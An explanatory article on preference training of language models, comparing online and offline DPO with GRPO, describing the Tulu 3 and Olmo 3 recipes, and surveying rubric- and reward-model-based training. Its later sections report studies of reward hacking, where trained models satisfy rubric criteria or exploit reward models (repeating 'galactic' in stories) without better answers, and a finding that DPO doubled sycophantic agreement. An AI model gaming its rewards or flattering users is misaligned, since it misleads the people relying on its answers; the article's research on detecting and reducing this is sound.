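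Lanchantin and colleagues describe online DPO as slightly better than GRPO, but the ranking depends on which model is the judge. On Arena-Hard, online DPO led 60.1 to 55.0 with an older version of GPT-4 as judge, while GRPO led 54.3 to 50.4 with GPT-4o.

Fresh samples may also reduce the drop in the log-probability of chosen answers, a fault that seems to come from the DPO loss. Tao and colleagues needed an extra term that rewards the chosen answer to stop DPO from ruining their coding model. The same term did not help semi-online and online DPO on mathematics, where the log-probability of chosen answers did not fall much. However, online runs often diverged suddenly, and on mathematics the answers could become so short that accuracy suffered if the reference model stayed fixed.

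The chat results deserve some caution, because the model probably learned some of what automatic judges score highly as well as how to give better answers. Online DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model to 62.8 on AlpacaEval, far above the 43.5 of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but it stayed below the larger model on Arena-Hard. The same training cut its MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on chat and math together avoided this drop and gave scores of 57.3 on MATH-500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval.

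### What carries over to code, conversation and fiction

Code is closest to the mathematics task because a program can check the output. Short programming exercises would probably benefit from fresh samples in the same way, but iterative DPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning on contest problems. Tests are also less reliable than comparing an answer with a known number. For coding agents, Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that a semi-online model could keep learning while slow attempts finish. This would help when one attempt can take an hour, but they did not try it.

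The experiment covers even less of multi-turn dialogue, because every WildChat prompt was a user's first message and the model never had to continue from its own earlier replies. Sampling fresh answers to recorded conversations doesn't remove the shift across turns, because the earlier replies still don't come from the model being trained.

The experiments had no preference label suited to fiction. Athene-RM-8B scores general helpfulness, and neither chat benchmark tests whether readers enjoy a story. Training may also reduce variety. On mathematics, the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities fell sharply in every version except offline DPO, where the measurement could have missed a fall because it used the starting model's answers. Entropy fell less on chat requests, but token entropy doesn't show whether ten stories from the trained model would still differ from one another.

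### Where open developers use DPO

In most published recipes, DPO comes between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. In the preference stage of *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. The team then trained with a version of DPO that averages log-ratios over tokens.

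The 8-billion-parameter model used 271,409 pairs. About 35% came from sets built for precise instruction-following, and the rest from reused fine-tuning prompts, WildChat and a general preference dataset. None of the sets was specifically for fiction or multi-turn dialogue.

Adding answers from the model being trained improved average performance over a dataset written entirely by other models, even though the set that included such answers had only 19,444 pairs. New prompts also helped, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not, and 383,000 pairs worked about as well as 64,000. Across 14 mixtures of data, the average benchmark score varied by less than two points, from 60.5 to 62.3.

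*Olmo 3* (2025), from the same institute, reports gains from all three stages for its reasoning models. Reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after supervised fine-tuning. DPO can therefore be useful preparation for reinforcement learning, even if it doesn't produce the best final model on its own.

Most of Olmo 3's pairs come from other models. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), its DPO data had three parts:

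| Type of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Delta learning | 125,000 |
| Judged by GPT-4.1 | 125,000 |
| Multi-turn | 10,000 |

Delta learning builds preference pairs without a judge. It takes the chosen answer from a strong model, such as Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much weaker model, such as Qwen3-0.6B, on the theory that the contrast between the answers matters more than the quality of either. Multi-turn pairs make up less than 4% of the total. Half of them are built from synthetic context, and half come from a model generating both sides of the conversation.

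The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with what a user says to please them) more than doubled after DPO, and reinforcement learning did not remove the increase. Training only on the delta pairs produced more sycophantic agreement than training only on the judged pairs.

Delta learning's benefits may also depend on which models write the answers. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested answers from different pairs of models. In one set of runs, answers from a single pair raised the average of seven benchmarks by 0.55%, and answers from a larger mix of pairs raised it by 1.45%. Most of the larger gain came from one benchmark, which improved by 6.36%. For OLMo2-1B, the model the prompts were designed for, answers from single pairs lowered the average by 0.14%.

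Among other open recipes, Lambert lists Liquid AI's LFM2, which uses DPO on semi-online data before reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, which combines DPO with a second offline loss in one stage. Of the 2026 recipes, *EngGPT2* pairs a strong model with a weak one, as Olmo 3 does, and *Limite 1B* averages log-ratios, as Tulu 3 does. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of multi-turn pairs.

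Closed laboratories publish little about their preference training, so outsiders cannot tell how much the strongest models rely on DPO. Lambert suspects that DPO helps most in recipes that learn from many teacher models, and that most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that could ultimately perform better.

### Rubrics for tasks without tests

The main rival to DPO on open-ended tasks is GRPO with a score from a reward model or a rubric. A rubric is a checklist written for one prompt. An LLM judge, often called the verifier, decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

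$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $s_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. A developer could also use these scores to choose pairs for online DPO. Tulu 3's four ratings already work much like a fixed rubric.

A rubric states what counts as good more explicitly than a single preference label, but a model can learn to satisfy the criteria without giving a better answer, which researchers call reward hacking. Adding up the criteria makes this easier, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains, because easy criteria can make up for a critical one. Suppose a rubric for the dinner assistant gives a weight of 3 to asking about allergies and a weight of 1 to each of four details of presentation. A reply that asks about allergies and gets one detail right scores 4/7, the same as a reply that never asks but gets all four details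 right.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated verifier errors from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, once with a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three frontier models then checked every criterion that the verifier had marked as newly met. The table shows how often all three rejected the verifier's decision.

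| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the reward kept rising after the answers had stopped improving. A typical mistake was to give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion.

A stronger verifier did not solve the problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who compared the answers without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most of the rubric's criteria rewarded answers for including something, and few penalised them for adding an error.

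Several groups are working on remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria during training, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, plant known biases in the judge to see when a model begins to exploit them.

### Reward models and the "galactic" stories

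Reward models can capture taste that is hard to write down, but long training exposes their faults. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*) used a variant of GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on stories, with the LitBench reward model as the only source of reward. They trained another version as a counsellor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. In both cases the reward rose throughout training, while scores on an outside benchmark rose and then fell.

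By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt, and about 60% of the counsellor's replies began with "Okay". One "Okay" does no harm. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the repetition, just as the judge in the online DPO experiment by Raychev and colleagues failed to detect the stock opening line. Offline DPO gives a model less opportunity to learn such tricks, but it also never scores the new habits the model develops.

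In Dynalize, a method by Baldo and colleagues, a second language model reads some of the answers every five updates and writes penalties for suspicious patterns. A judge then applies the penalties to every new answer.

| Training | Stories, best | Stories, final | Counselling, best | Counselling, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 3.92 | 3.80 |

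GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged the counselling benchmark shown here, so the scores could favour Dynalize. Another judge, Kimi-K3, produced the same ranking, with final scores of 3.54 and 4.06. These scores are still automatic and don't show whether readers or patients would prefer the results.

Baldo and colleagues also trained the counsellor on conversations of up to four replies with a simulated patient, so that the reward model could see earlier replies. The benchmark score still rose and then fell. They then trained a new version of the reward model on the original 30,000 preference pairs plus about 15,000 that targeted the known tricks. Its accuracy on test pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and a policy trained with it exploited it in mostly different ways.
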